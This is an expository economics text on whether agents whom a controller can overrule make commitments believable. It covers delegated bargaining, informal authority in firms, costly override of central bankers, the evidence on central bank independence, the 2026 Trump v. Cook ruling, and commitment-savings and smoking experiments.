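Delays in renegotiation can also help make a commitment believable. *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* considers a seller who sends an intermediary to bargain with a buyer. The intermediary can break off the talks and return to the seller for new terms, but this takes time, and the delay preserves part of the commitment. If the players are patient enough, the seller always gains from using the intermediary. When the model adds a market in which traders search for one another, the gain shrinks as searching becomes more efficient.

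### A controller with full power

The table shows what each result needs and what happens to it if the controller can see everything the agent sees, change its pay and instructions at any moment, reverse its decisions, and dismiss it, all at no cost and without anyone's consent.

| Result | What makes the agent believable | What full power does |
|---|---|---|
| Vickers; Fershtman and Judd | Outsiders can see the contract, and it stays as it is | The controller can change it |
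| Katz's exception | The principal needs the contract for another purpose, such as getting the agent to work | The controller can dictate the agent's choices, so it no longer needs the contract |
| Koçkesen and Ok | Outsiders can see a costly hiring, and the contract is fixed once the game begins | The controller can change the contract during the game |
| Gerratana and Koçkesen | The principal can't see the other side's move and can't dictate the reply | The controller can do both |
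| Caillaud and colleagues | The first contract is public, and the agent has private information and can turn down new terms | The controller can replace an agent who refuses |
| *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* | Changing the terms takes time | The controller can act at once |

Full power over the agent defeats the commitment in all of these models. Renegotiation requires both sides to agree, and the later models work by giving the agent a reason to refuse a new deal, or the principal a reason to distrust it. A principal who can give orders doesn't need a deal. In the ultimatum game with $3 at stake, a responder who could order her agent to accept wouldn't need to know which offer had come in, since accepting is better than rejecting in both cases.

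A principal who can watch and direct an agent completely avoids the ordinary problems of employing one, but this is also one of the conditions under which Katz proved that secret contracts can't commit anybody. So an agent works as a commitment only because the principal's control over him is imperfect. An owner undermines his own promise if he says that his safety officer is entirely independent, and also that he knows everything she does and can correct her at any time.

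Private information is the hardest of these protections to remove in practice. Dismissing an expert doesn't give the controller the expert's knowledge, so a controller that can't tell which products are faulty may have to keep relying on the person who can. But this protects a promise only if the controller needs the information to break it. For example, a firm can cancel the withdrawal of a profitable product without understanding its fault.

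Some of Schelling's examples avoid the problem because the principal gives away something it can't easily recover. He mentions supplying South Korean troops with ammunition, or giving them access to prisoner-of-war camps so they could release the prisoners on their own initiative. Once the prisoners have gone, no order can bring them back. A commander whom the government can recall by telephone is a much weaker commitment, even if he has a fierce reputation.

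Few controllers have complete power, and even a modest obstacle to changing an agent's contract can make some commitments believable. In the output example, once the rival has responded to a bonus of b per unit, the owner gains b²/4 by secretly cancelling it. With a bonus of 3, cancelling raises the owner's profit from 18 to 20.25, a gain of 2.25. If the rival knows that rewriting the contract would cost the owner 1, it can believe in any bonus up to 2. A bonus of 2 brings the owner about 17.78, compared with 16 without commitment. If rewriting costs 2.25 or more, the owner can earn the full 18, even though he is free to change the contract at any time.

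## Why would a controller leave alone a decision it could reverse?

The owner in the last example keeps his word because he would lose something by changing the manager's contract. Inside an organization there is often no contract to change. A boss who lets a subordinate make a decision can take it back just by saying so. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999), in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, argue that all delegation inside organizations is like this. Decision rights there are "loaned, not owned", because the boss can always overturn what a subordinate decides. To hand over a decision for good, she has to move it outside the organization, for example by selling the division that makes it.

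Some of these loans still last for years. Baker and colleagues explain this with relational contracts, which are understandings that no court enforces and that hold only because both sides value the future relationship.

### A promise to approve bad projects

In one model, a subordinate looks for projects and his boss can veto any of them. Their interests differ, so some projects he likes are bad for her. If he expects her to veto those, he has less reason to look for projects at all, so she promises to approve whatever he proposes. The promise is hard to keep only when he proposes a project that is bad for her.

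Suppose he finds one project a year as long as he trusts her. Four projects in five earn her 5 and one in five costs her 10, so she makes 4 − 2 = 2 a year on average. If he stops trusting her, he stops looking, and she makes nothing.

Now he brings her a project that will cost her 10. If she vetoes it, she saves 10 today and loses his trust for good. If she approves it, she loses 10 and keeps an arrangement worth 2 a year from next year on. Her choice depends on how much she values future money. If her discount rate is r, a payment of 1 due in a year is worth 1/(1 + r) to her today. A gain of G every year, starting next year, is then worth

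G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … = G/r

Let L be her loss from approving the bad project. She keeps her promise only if

L ≤ G/r

At a discount rate of 0.1, the future is worth 2/0.1 = 20 to her, so she accepts the loss of 10. At 0.25, it is worth only 8, less than the loss, so she vetoes the project. The subordinate can make the same calculation on his first day, so the boss with the higher discount rate can never start the arrangement.

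Suppose that one year he unexpectedly proposes a project that would cost her 30. She vetoes it at either rate. Even if the patient boss has sincerely approved every bad project for twenty years, she would never have kept her promise for a loss above 20, and no earlier project had cost her more than 10. Promises like hers hold in ordinary times and fail when the most is at stake. The limit depends on what the relationship is worth to her, not on the harm a veto might do to anyone else.

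Bad times can also lower the limit. Suppose the patient boss has a one-in-ten chance each year of losing her job, and doesn't care what her successor earns. The arrangement is then worth 2 × 0.9/(0.1 + 0.1) = 9 to her, so she vetoes the project that costs 10. A company that is running out of money or about to change hands is in much the same position, so its safety officer could lose her protection just as her decisions become expensive.

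### What the boss knows

Baker and colleagues point out that the boss's information affects her temptation to break the promise, as well as the quality of her decisions. Suppose the average project earns her 2, and she can't tell a good project from a bad one until it is under way. She then approves them all and is never tempted to reject one. If she learns to read the proposals, she can identify the projects that will cost her 10, and she then needs patience to keep her word.

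Being informed may leave a boss worse off. With a discount rate of 0.25, she makes 2 a year if she is uninformed but nothing if she is informed, because her subordinate then expects her to use what she knows.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) also gives ignorance a central role. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the model, a boss and a subordinate each investigate the possible projects and may or may not learn what they are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because she might do worse by choosing blindly. He then has real authority, although she keeps formal authority.

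A subordinate's work matters only when his boss hasn't found the answer herself. If she finds it 20% of the time, his work counts in the other 80% of cases. If she looks harder and finds it 60% of the time, his work counts in only 40%, so he makes less effort. She might therefore gain by promising to leave him alone. Aghion and Tirole note that a promise to spend her time playing golf wouldn't be credible, since she would rather be checking his projects. Hiring more people than she can properly supervise is credible, and in their model the best size for a firm always leaves the boss overloaded.

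Urgency has a similar effect. The sooner a product will become obsolete, the less the boss gains by delaying it to investigate. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors who see the annual report only when it is finished and usually have to accept it.

A boss may rubber-stamp a decision because she doesn't know it is bad for her, or knowingly accept a bad decision to keep a relational contract. The two cases look the same to an outsider, but the first boss may start overruling people after she hires a good adviser, while the second will do so when the harm from a decision outweighs the value of the relationship.

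Aghion and Tirole also sketch how a patient superior with many subordinates could build a reputation for overruling them only in important matters. This makes sense if only the superior's interests count, but it doesn't protect outsiders who rely on a subordinate's decision in an important matter. The neighbours of a chemical plant, for example, need its safety manager to be free to shut it down.

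### When overruling has a price

Overruling may also carry a direct cost. Lohmann's *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003) returns to her 1992 model, in which a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can override the banker, but only at a fixed cost.

Geraats (2005), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, gives a version that is simple enough to work through. Measure inflation from the official target, so that 0 means on target. The government is tempted to stimulate the economy with some extra inflation and would like a rate of 1. The banker cares only about inflation, and his preferred rate varies but is 0 on average. If he chooses a rate π, leaving him alone costs the government (π − 1)²/2, while overriding him costs it C. It leaves him alone if

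(π − 1)²/2 ≤ C

which means that π is within √(2C) of 1. If C = 1/2, the government tolerates any rate from 0 to 2, and within that range the banker does as he likes.

Suppose the central banker wants a rate of −1. The government would lose 2 by leaving that alone, so it would accept a loss of 1/2 to override him and set the rate at 1. He prefers 0 to 1, so he chooses 0, the lowest rate the government will accept. Lohmann writes that the central bank gives way "not all the time, and not all the way, but some". Because he yields in advance, the government never has to override him.

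In this example the banker's preferred rate is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so he gets it about 48% of the time. The other 52% of the time he yields, nearly always by allowing more inflation than he wants, and average inflation is about 0.39. If C rises to 2, the range widens to −1 to 3 and he gets his preferred rate 84% of the time. If C is 0, the range shrinks to a single point and he does exactly what the government wants.

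The condition has the same form as the one for the boss and her subordinate. If the patient boss vetoes a project, she loses a relationship worth 20, so she will overrule her subordinate only when his project would leave her more than 20 worse off. A subordinate who knows this won't propose the project that would leave her 30 worse off. He will propose something milder, and she will still never have used her veto.

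Lohmann thinks it is useful for the central banker to yield, because a rigid rule does damage in a war or a bank run. The banker's independence protects the public from ordinary political pressure, and the threat of override makes him respond to extraordinary events. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that this works as well as Lohmann claims only if the government can precisely choose both the banker's preferences and the cost of overriding him. They also doubt that anyone can define the emergencies. British law lets the Treasury instruct the Bank of England for a limited time in "extreme economic circumstances", and an opportunistic government could claim that such circumstances existed whenever it wanted to.

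Geraats adds that a banker can make the government more reluctant to overrule him by being secretive. If the government can't see the financial disturbances he is responding to, it can't tell whether his decision reflects his own preferences or the state of the economy, and it doesn't know what decision to put in its place. In her example with C = 1/2, hiding this information widens the range in which he can act freely, from 2 to more than 5. He keeps some freedom even when C = 0. She thinks this helps to explain how the United States Federal Reserve, under its chairman Paul Volcker, kept Congress from intervening during its painful campaign against inflation in the early 1980s. The Federal Reserve had changed its methods in 1979, which made it harder to tell whether policy or the markets had pushed up interest rates.

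Secrecy is a poor way to protect promises to outsiders. If a safety committee hides its evidence from the board, so that the board is afraid to overrule it, the committee will usually be hiding that evidence from the public too, and the public then has to trust the committee's judgement.

### Where the price comes from

Lohmann's answer is publicity. She compares a man who asks a woman in a restaurant how she would feel about marrying him with a couple who say yes to a priest in front of their relatives. Only the man in the restaurant can argue later about what he promised. Similarly, a politician can claim that reporters misquoted him about inflation, but he can't explain away firing a central banker, which tends to make the front page. Voters may then punish him, unions may demand higher wages because they expect inflation, and investors may move their money abroad. Lohmann calls this an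 audience cost.

Whether a controller leaves a decision alone depends largely on who is watching. Voters can remove a government, but they notice only simple events and rarely listen to excuses. Specialists can tell a justified exception from a betrayal, but they are too few to do a government much harm. Lohmann thinks a good institution needs several audiences that watch different things.

The firm with the faulty product has less reason to keep its promise if buyers are unlikely to notice a breach. Suppose it now sells to the same buyers every year, with a one-in-five chance of a fault each time, and they will stop buying for good if they catch it leaving a faulty product on sale. Their trust is worth 13 a year to the firm, or 130 in total at a discount rate of 0.1. If they notice every breach, the firm will pay 10 to withdraw a faulty product. But if they notice only one breach in twenty,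 a breach costs the firm 6.5 on average, so it does better to leave the product on sale.

Overruling a subordinate can also be expensive if it leads to a resignation. Baker and colleagues assume that the boss can always carry out her own decision. Marino, Matsusaka and Zábojník (2006), in *Disobedience and Authority*, study decisions that only the subordinate can carry out. Their example is a university dean who sets teaching standards that tenured professors then follow half-heartedly. The dean's main sanction is dismissal, which is a weak threat if the professors are expensive to replace or don't mind looking for other jobs. In American surveys from 1996–97 and 2002, Marino and colleagues found that workers had more autonomy when they would be expensive to replace and when they had good prospects elsewhere.

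A controller can have the legal right to give an order and still be unable to enforce it, as OpenAI's board discovered in November 2023 when most of the staff threatened to leave over its dismissal of the chief executive. The threat of resignation protects a guarantor only if the controller needs the guarantor's cooperation, or that of people who would resign in sympathy. A safety officer who resigns doesn't stop the sales department from selling the product, although her resignation may alert the buyers.

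A controller may also leave a decision alone because reversing it requires other people's consent. Lohmann's example is the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. The regional states appointed most of its governing council, and changing the law that guaranteed its independence required the consent of the parliamentary chamber they controlled. The federal government still got the reorganizations it wanted in 1957 and 1992, or something close to them, after delays and political damage. Lohmann reports that the states fiercely defended their right to appoint council members but paid little attention to inflation, so people with a veto may not defend what the public was counting on.

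Reversing a decision can be useless if the opportunity passes before the reversal takes effect. Lohmann discusses countries whose people do business in US dollars, so their governments can't print money to create a surprise boom. A government could bring back a national currency, but doing so would take more than a couple of weeks, and nobody could keep it secret. By the time the new money was ready, prices would have adjusted.

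A milder form of delay lets the subordinate begin without asking. Aghion and Tirole describe a boss who doesn't approve projects beforehand but can stop them later at a cost. If stopping one costs her 20, she will tolerate a mistake that costs her 5 and reverse one that costs her 50. They note that part of the cost of stopping may be a payment, such as the severance package of a manager who loses control in a takeover. A fixed payment like this is a weak protection against a rich controller, because it doesn't grow with the stakes.

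### A record without overrides

If a company reports that its board hasn't overruled its safety committee in ten years, that doesn't by itself show that the committee is independent. In Lohmann's model, the government never overrides the banker, whether he gets his own way 84% of the time, 48% of the time or not at all. The number of overrides therefore can't be used to measure his independence. Aghion and Tirole make the same point about measuring real authority inside firms. Anyone who counts how often superiors overrule their subordinates has to correct for subordinates who hold back their preferred projects because they know the projects won't go through.

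The ten years may also have been easy. *Credibility of Policies versus Credibility of Policymakers* models a government that announces a fixed exchange rate and keeps it in good times. Even a tough government may devalue if unemployment gets too high. A long record of keeping the rate fixed through mild years is therefore only weak evidence of what a government will do in a slump.

Aghion and Tirole suggest that researchers can also find out who really decides by asking the people involved, looking at whom the decisions benefit, or seeing whom others in the organization try to win over. For the safety committee, the most useful evidence would be a decision that stood even though it cost the company a great deal and the board openly opposed it. It would also help to know whether managers who want a product approved go to the committee or straight to the chief executive. If the committee often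 changes its draft conclusions after informal talks with management, it has probably kept its clean record by anticipating objections.

Overrides do happen in practice. Geraats notes that they could occur in her model if the banker were unsure what the government wanted, because he might then go slightly too far by mistake. An outsider can learn more from one override than from ten years without one, because it shows roughly where the limit lies and what the government gave up to enforce it.

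A guarantor can also choose to be overruled. The banker in the model yields because he cares only about the inflation rate and prefers 0 to 1. If he also cared about warning the public, he might insist on −1 and make the government override him openly. He would get an inflation rate he liked less, but people would learn that the decision was no longer his.

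## What happened when governments handed interest rates to officials they appoint?

Central banking is the longest-studied case of a controller, here the government, appointing its own guarantor. A central bank sets the interest rate, which affects how much people borrow and spend, and therefore how fast prices rise. The audience is everyone who agrees a wage or a price in advance and must guess what inflation will be.

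### Why a government would give up the interest rate

Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government that chooses the best policy anew each year can end up worse off than one bound by a fixed rule, even if it wants only what its citizens want. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) turned this argument into a theory of inflation. Its model uses unemployment, but the argument is easier to follow with output.

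Let π be the inflation rate in per cent, and let πe be the rate people expected when they signed their contracts. If prices rise faster than expected, wages lag behind, firms hire more people, and output rises above its normal level. Suppose each point of surprise inflation adds 1% to output:

y = π − πe

The government dislikes inflation. It would also like output to be 4% above normal, perhaps because taxes and monopolies hold normal output down. It tries to make this loss as small as possible:

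L = π² + 0.5(y − 4)²

Suppose it announces zero inflation and people believe it. If it keeps its word, output stays normal and the loss is 0 + 0.5 × 16 = 8. But a little inflation costs almost nothing and brings output closer to the target. For any given expectation, the government's best choice is

π = (πe + 4)/3

When people expect 0, it therefore chooses 1.33, and its loss falls to 5.33.

People can work this out too, so they don't expect 0. If they expect 1, the government chooses 1.67, which is still more than they expected. It chooses the rate they expect only when they expect 2. Inflation is then 2%, output is normal, and the loss is 4 + 8 = 12. The government would have been better off if it had been unable to break its promise.

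Concern for its reputation might lead a government to keep its promise. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (1983), Barro and Gordon considered a public that reacts to a broken promise by expecting high inflation for a while. Suppose people expect inflation of 2 for one year and then trust the government again. Breaking the promise lowers the government's loss by 8 − 5.33 = 2.67 this year and raises it by 12 − 8 = 4 next year, so the government keeps its word if its discount rate is 50% or less. A government that expects to lose the next election may have a higher discount rate and break its promise.

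### Two kinds of banker

Rogoff (1985) proposed the inflation-averse central banker that Lohmann later used in her model. If the banker's weight on output is 1/8 instead of 1/2, the same calculation gives inflation of 4 × 1/8 = 0.5. A banker who doesn't care about output at all would deliver zero inflation but would also ignore recessions.

To see the downside, suppose that after people sign their contracts, luck raises or lowers output by 3, with equal chances. A banker who puts weight w on output lets it move by 3/(1 + w) and offsets the rest through inflation. The table gives the results, measured by the government's own loss.

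| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Swings in output | Government's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government | 2 | ±2 | 15 |
| A banker with weight 1/8 on output | 0.5 | ±2.67 | 11.92 |
| A banker with no weight on output | 0 | ±3 | 12.5 |
| A banker with the government's weight and a penalty for inflation | 0 | ±2 | 11 |

Rogoff's best banker is therefore stricter than the government, but not a fanatic.

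The last row shows Walsh's (1995) solution, a contract that penalizes the banker for inflation, so that the government needn't find someone with unusual tastes. In the example the penalty is 4 per point of inflation. When inflation is 0 and output is 4 below the target, the government would gain 0.5 × 2 × 4 = 4 per point from slightly higher inflation, and the penalty exactly offsets that gain. The banker still responds to good and bad luck as the government would.

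Economists often treat the Bundesbank as an example of Rogoff's banker. New Zealand came closer to Walsh's scheme with a 1989 law under which the government and the governor of the Reserve Bank sign a published agreement on inflation. The bank decides how to meet the target but sets the target jointly with the government.

### McCallum's objection

McCallum (1995) argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that contracts that penalize a central banker don't remove the temptation to cheat and "merely relocate it", because the government has to enforce the penalty and has the same reason to cheat as before.

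Suppose again that luck plays no part, and that people see the penalty and expect zero inflation. Once they have signed their contracts, the government can gain 2.67 by cancelling the penalty and letting the banker choose inflation of 1.33. People foresee this and expect inflation of 2. Rogoff's banker has the same problem. When people expect 0.5, the government would prefer 1.5, and it can replace him with someone who will deliver it. This is a form of renegotiation, which also undermined the hired agents in the delegation games.

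New Zealand's agreement originally set an inflation target of 0 to 2%. After the 1996 election a new coalition widened it to 0 to 3%, and in 2002 another government raised the floor to 1%. These changes show that the target lasted only as long as the government wanted it, but they were small and public, and inflation stayed low, so they hardly show a government cheating its citizens.

McCallum also doubted that central bankers were as prone to creating excess inflation as the models assumed. A central banker can respond to a recession without raising average inflation, and one who understands why the models predict excess inflation may choose not to create it.

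Defenders of delegation replied that changing the arrangement is costly. According to Rotondi's *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation* (2000), which shares its title with an earlier paper by Jensen, Persson and Tabellini thought delegation would be credible if a sudden change carried a high cost while existing wage contracts lasted. In the example, the government would lose by cancelling the penalty if the fixed cost of doing so were above 2.67. Lohmann's model of override relies on a fixed cost of this kind.

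Jensen (1997) included the cost of rewriting in the government's loss and found that it wasn't enough. He assumed that this cost rises steeply with the size of the change. Suppose it equals the square of the change in the penalty. The government's best choice is then to announce a penalty of 4.2 per point and cut it to 3.6 once people have signed their contracts. Everyone expects the cut, and inflation is 0.2. The government's loss is 8.4, made up of 8 for the missing output, 0.04 for inflation and 0.36 for the rewriting. That is well below 12, but no finite cost in this model brings the loss down to 8. Bilbiie (2006), in *Deus ex machina*, reached the same conclusion in two other standard models of monetary policy.

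The result depends heavily on how much a government loses by breaking its promise a little rather than completely. If a first small change does it almost no harm, the government will always make that change. It can make small changes to a target, a budget or a bonus, but it can't partly dismiss a governor. Dismissal looks more like a fixed loss, which can protect the whole promise.

Jensen also finds that when the game repeats every year, a contract that is costly to change makes a promise of zero inflation harder to keep. A government that sets policy itself will keep the promise if its discount rate is at most 50%, but with the contract above, the rate must be at most 5%. The cost of rewriting the contract cuts the gain from cheating from 2.67 to 0.38, but it cuts the following year's punishment even more, from 4 to 0.4, because people then expect inflation of only 0.2 even from a government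 they distrust. Still, failure does less harm under the contract, where a government whose discount rate is above the limit loses 8.4 a year, compared with 12 for one above the limit without the contract.

In the replies to Jensen, someone other than the government has a reason to resist changes to the arrangement. In Rotondi's version, the banker announces his own inflation target and wants to be known for meeting it. High but finite costs of replacing him can then make the arrangement believable. Al-Nowaihi and Levine accept that a Walsh contract is open to renegotiation, but point out that the public can easily see a change and punish the government for it. According to Rotondi, Jensen answered that this assumes away secret deals between the government and the banker.

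Perino's *How Delegation Improves Commitment* (2008) takes a middle position. If the best policy is the same whatever happens, McCallum is right, and the government might as well commit to the policy directly. If the policy has to respond to events, delegation improves credibility. This seems sensible, since it is much easier to name an official in a law than to list the right interest rate for every future crisis.

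### What the inflation figures show

The best-known evidence comes from Alesina and Summers (1993), who compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 using an index of central bank independence. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent banks, and their inflation averaged 3.0% and 3.2%. New Zealand, which had not yet reformed its central bank, and Spain had the least independent banks, and their inflation averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Independence had no clear relation to unemployment, growth, or how much growth fluctuated. It therefore seemed to lower inflation without the larger swings in output that Rogoff's model predicted.

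Sixteen countries is a small sample, and all of them had courts and parliaments that generally took the law seriously. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) collected central bank laws from 72 countries for the years 1950 to 1989. Greater legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. There, inflation was more closely related to how often the governor changed. Iceland replaced its governor about 0.03 times a year and Argentina 0.93 times, so an Argentine governor lasted about 13 months on average.

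Cargill and O'Driscoll (2012), in *Measuring Central Bank Independence, Policy Implications, and Federal Reserve Independence*, note that the modern idea of central bank independence concentrates on the legal relationship. But an Argentine governor's legal term told investors little about how long he would stay, so a guarantor's charter can be a poor guide to its independence. Turnover is an imperfect measure too. A governor may last for decades because he does as the government asks, and a government may sack its governor because inflation is already high.

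Klomp and de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies of central bank independence and found signs of publication bias, meaning that journals were more likely to print results showing that independence works. After they corrected for this, independence was still linked to lower inflation.

Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson (2008) asked why reform worked in some countries and not in others. They expected it to matter most where politicians face a moderate level of constraint. If courts, parliaments and voters already restrain a government strongly, its policies are probably reasonable before the reform, while a government that nothing restrains can ignore the new law. In their data, inflation did fall most in the middle group. They also found that a government that can no longer print money to please its supporters may spend more on them instead, which they called a seesaw effect.

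Zimbabwe is the extreme case. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, it made its central bank independent in 1995, when inflation was about 20%. Inflation was about 140% by 2002 and about 66,000% by 2007. Despite the law, President Mugabe's government could still get what it wanted from the bank.

### Which came first?

All this evidence has a weakness, because the countries that made their central banks independent didn't do so at random. A population that hates inflation may vote for governments that avoid it and also approve of a strict central bank. Public opinion would then explain both the bank's independence and the low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have had low inflation after the Second World War under almost any central bank law. Comparing each country before and after reform helps only partly, because many governments reformed their central banks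 in the 1990s, when inflation was falling nearly everywhere, and some did so because they had already decided to bring inflation down.

In *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995), the best-known version of this argument, Posen held that legal independence achieves little unless a coalition in society is committed to defending it. He thought the crucial members of that coalition were banks and other financial firms, because they lose from inflation. Rotondi notes that Posen gave no formal model and that Alesina considered his evidence controversial.

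The two sides disagree less than they seem to. If Posen is right that bankers' lobbying protects the central bank, the law still gives the lobby something definite to defend. But a country that copies the law without having such a lobby should expect less from it, much as Acemoglu and his colleagues found for countries with weak constraints.

### The president and the Federal Reserve

In most of this literature, the question seemed settled for the United States. The Federal Reserve, its central bank, has a board of seven governors, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms for staggered 14-year terms. The president may remove them only "for cause". They share decisions on interest rates with representatives of the regional reserve banks, which commercial banks own.

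The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) traces the idea back to the Revolutionary War, when Congress had printed so much money that its currency was nearly worthless. To restore its credit, the Court wrote, Congress had "to tie its own hands" by giving the power to create money to a bank with private shareholders. Two later national banks had similar protection, but their charters expired. President Andrew Jackson couldn't control the Second Bank of the United States, because private shareholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, but he vetoed the renewal of its charter in 1832. A guarantor whose mandate expires depends on the controller's goodwill at renewal, so the controller can end the arrangement without dismissing anyone.

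Nobody tested the Federal Reserve's protection by trying to fire a governor until August 2025. President Donald Trump had been demanding lower interest rates and repeatedly attacking the chairman, Jerome Powell. On 20 August, the head of a federal housing agency accused Lisa Cook, a governor, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. Less than half an hour later, Trump wrote online that she must resign, and on 25 August he announced that he had fired her. Cook denied the fraud and sued. *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (Khaleej Times, 2026) quotes a statement in which she called the charge "a manufactured pretext" for punishing her votes on interest rates.

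The Court had already hinted at its view in May 2025, when it let Trump keep two members of federal labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals, but called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity". Zawya's *US Supreme Court says Fed is unique*, a Reuters report, described analysts' relief and noted that the possibility of Powell's dismissal had unsettled financial markets.

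It is hard to measure how much investors care about the Federal Reserve's independence. On 21 April 2025, as Trump attacked Powell, the Fed's chair, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 2.4% and the dollar fell too, but investors were also worried about new tariffs. The day after Trump announced the dismissal of Cook, a Fed governor, the index rose by about 0.4%. That is poor evidence that investors were indifferent, because they may have expected the courts to stop him or thought that one of the board's seven seats mattered little.

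On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled five to four that Cook could stay in office while her lawsuit continued. The government had argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that this would amount to letting the president fire governors at will. If a governor knew that any past misstep could serve as a pretext, Roberts wrote, it would "weigh on him as he decided what to say and how to vote". The banker in Lohmann's model likewise yields before anyone overrules him.

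On the same day, the Court ruled the opposite way for most other agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter* it upheld the firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission and overturned a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect such officials. As AP reported in *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026), the reasoning also applies to the agencies that oversee labour relations and consumer safety. Congress had similarly protected their members from dismissal, and for 91 years people had reason to think that protection would hold. So an outsider could not tell from a law's wording alone which guarantors were safe.

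The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception to the new rule so far. The exception rests on history, chiefly the early national banks. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions.

The majority said that any change to the scheme must come from Congress, so the president, who appoints the governors and wants lower rates, can't cancel their protection by himself. He would need a majority in both houses, and in the Senate he would usually need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Congress could repeal the protection with an ordinary law, so the strength of the commitment depends on how hard such a law is to pass.

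Appointments give the president a slower way to influence interest rates, but they haven't worked as he hoped. Trump replaced Powell with Kevin Warsh when Powell's term as chairman ended in May 2026. Powell stayed on as a governor, although Trump had threatened to fire him if he did, so Trump could not fill his seat. In September the Federal Reserve raised interest rates under Warsh. The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed’s Cook with fresh White House inquiry* quotes analyst Krishna Guha, who thought Trump blamed the board for constraining Warsh. Governor Cook has always voted with the majority on the rate-setting committee, so removing her would not have reversed any past decision. It would have opened a seat for Trump to fill and shown the other governors that he could remove them too.

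The ruling protected Cook on narrow grounds. The Court held that the law entitled her to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that a social media post was not enough. It said that cause must meet a "substantial threshold", which depends partly on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. It did not say whether mortgage fraud would qualify, or whether Cook had committed any.

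Trump responded by arranging a hearing. In October 2026 he formed a committee to investigate Cook and advise him whether there was cause to remove her. Its members are Kevin Hassett, who is his economic policy assistant; the head of the federal agency that handles employment discrimination; and the acting head of the government's ethics office, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026). The committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December. In November Cook's lawyer said that she had "no legal obligation" to appear and would not take part unless the terms changed, CBS News reported in *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes*.

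The president has therefore chosen the people who will advise him on whether he has a good reason to fire her. If he fires her on their advice, federal judges, whom he can't dismiss, will have to decide whether the reason is good enough.

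## Do people stay bound by helpers they could overrule?

Economists cannot assign central bank independence at random, but they can offer commitments to randomly chosen savers and smokers and compare them with those who got no offer. In these experiments, the person who makes the commitment is also the one who will want to escape it, and the arrangements differ in how easily she can.

### A bank that can refuse

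The best-known experiment took place at the Green Bank of Caraga, a small rural bank in the Philippines. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), had the bank offer 710 randomly chosen clients a savings account called SEED, which locked up their money until they reached a date or savings goal they had set. The account paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary one, but 202 of the clients (28%) still opened it.

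The bank released money early only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and it required a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's papers as proof. Nobody used these exceptions in the first six months. A client couldn't dismiss the bank's staff or change its rules, so opening an account meant giving up the power of release. The one loophole was that a client saving towards a target amount could borrow the rest from a friend for five minutes and withdraw everything, but Ashraf and colleagues found no evidence that anybody did.

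After a year, savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients offered the SEED account than in the control group, an extra rise of about 81% of their original balances. This difference is only weakly significant, and the SEED group's average gain is statistically indistinguishable from that of a third group, whom the bank's marketers visited with the same encouragement to save but no new account. The evidence is stronger when we count people instead of pesos, because a few large savers can't dominate the result. Clients in the SEED group were 10 percentage points more likely than the control group to increase their savings, and about 6 points more likely than clients who got only the visit.

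Most of the gain came from a minority of clients. Half of the SEED clients deposited nothing beyond the opening minimum, and only six of the 62 who chose a target amount reached it within a year. But when 110 of the accounts with a target date came due, the owners of 109 left the money in.

Some clients may have wanted protection from their relatives as much as from themselves. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer gave women more say in household decisions, and attributes part of the account's appeal to the owner's sole control over it. A woman with a SEED account could truthfully tell her husband that she couldn't get at the money. That would be closer to Seip's view that people bind others than to the story of Ulysses, who had himself bound. But married women were no more likely than single women to open an account, which counts somewhat against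 this explanation.

The same bank later offered smokers a stronger contract. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes how bank staff approached smokers in the street and invited them to deposit the money they would normally spend on cigarettes. After six months the smokers took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave everyone else's to charity. The deposit resembles the bond posted by the firm with the faulty product, except that whether the smoker forfeits it depends on a urine test. Because the money went to charity, the bank had nothing to gain by failing anyone.

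Only 11% of the smokers signed up. They deposited 550 pesos on average, roughly the cost of six months' cigarettes, and 66% of them failed the test and lost the money. Yet smokers who were offered the contract were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass than those who weren't. If the offer affected only the people who signed, the contract made roughly a quarter of them quit (3 ÷ 11).

Giné and colleagues put more trust in a surprise test at twelve months, because a smoker could have passed the earlier one by abstaining for a few days. By then the bank had returned or given away all the money, so nobody had a financial reason to cheat. Smokers who had received the offer were still 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was about 9% to 15%. So some people no longer needed the commitment to stay off cigarettes.

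### Helpers who can only talk

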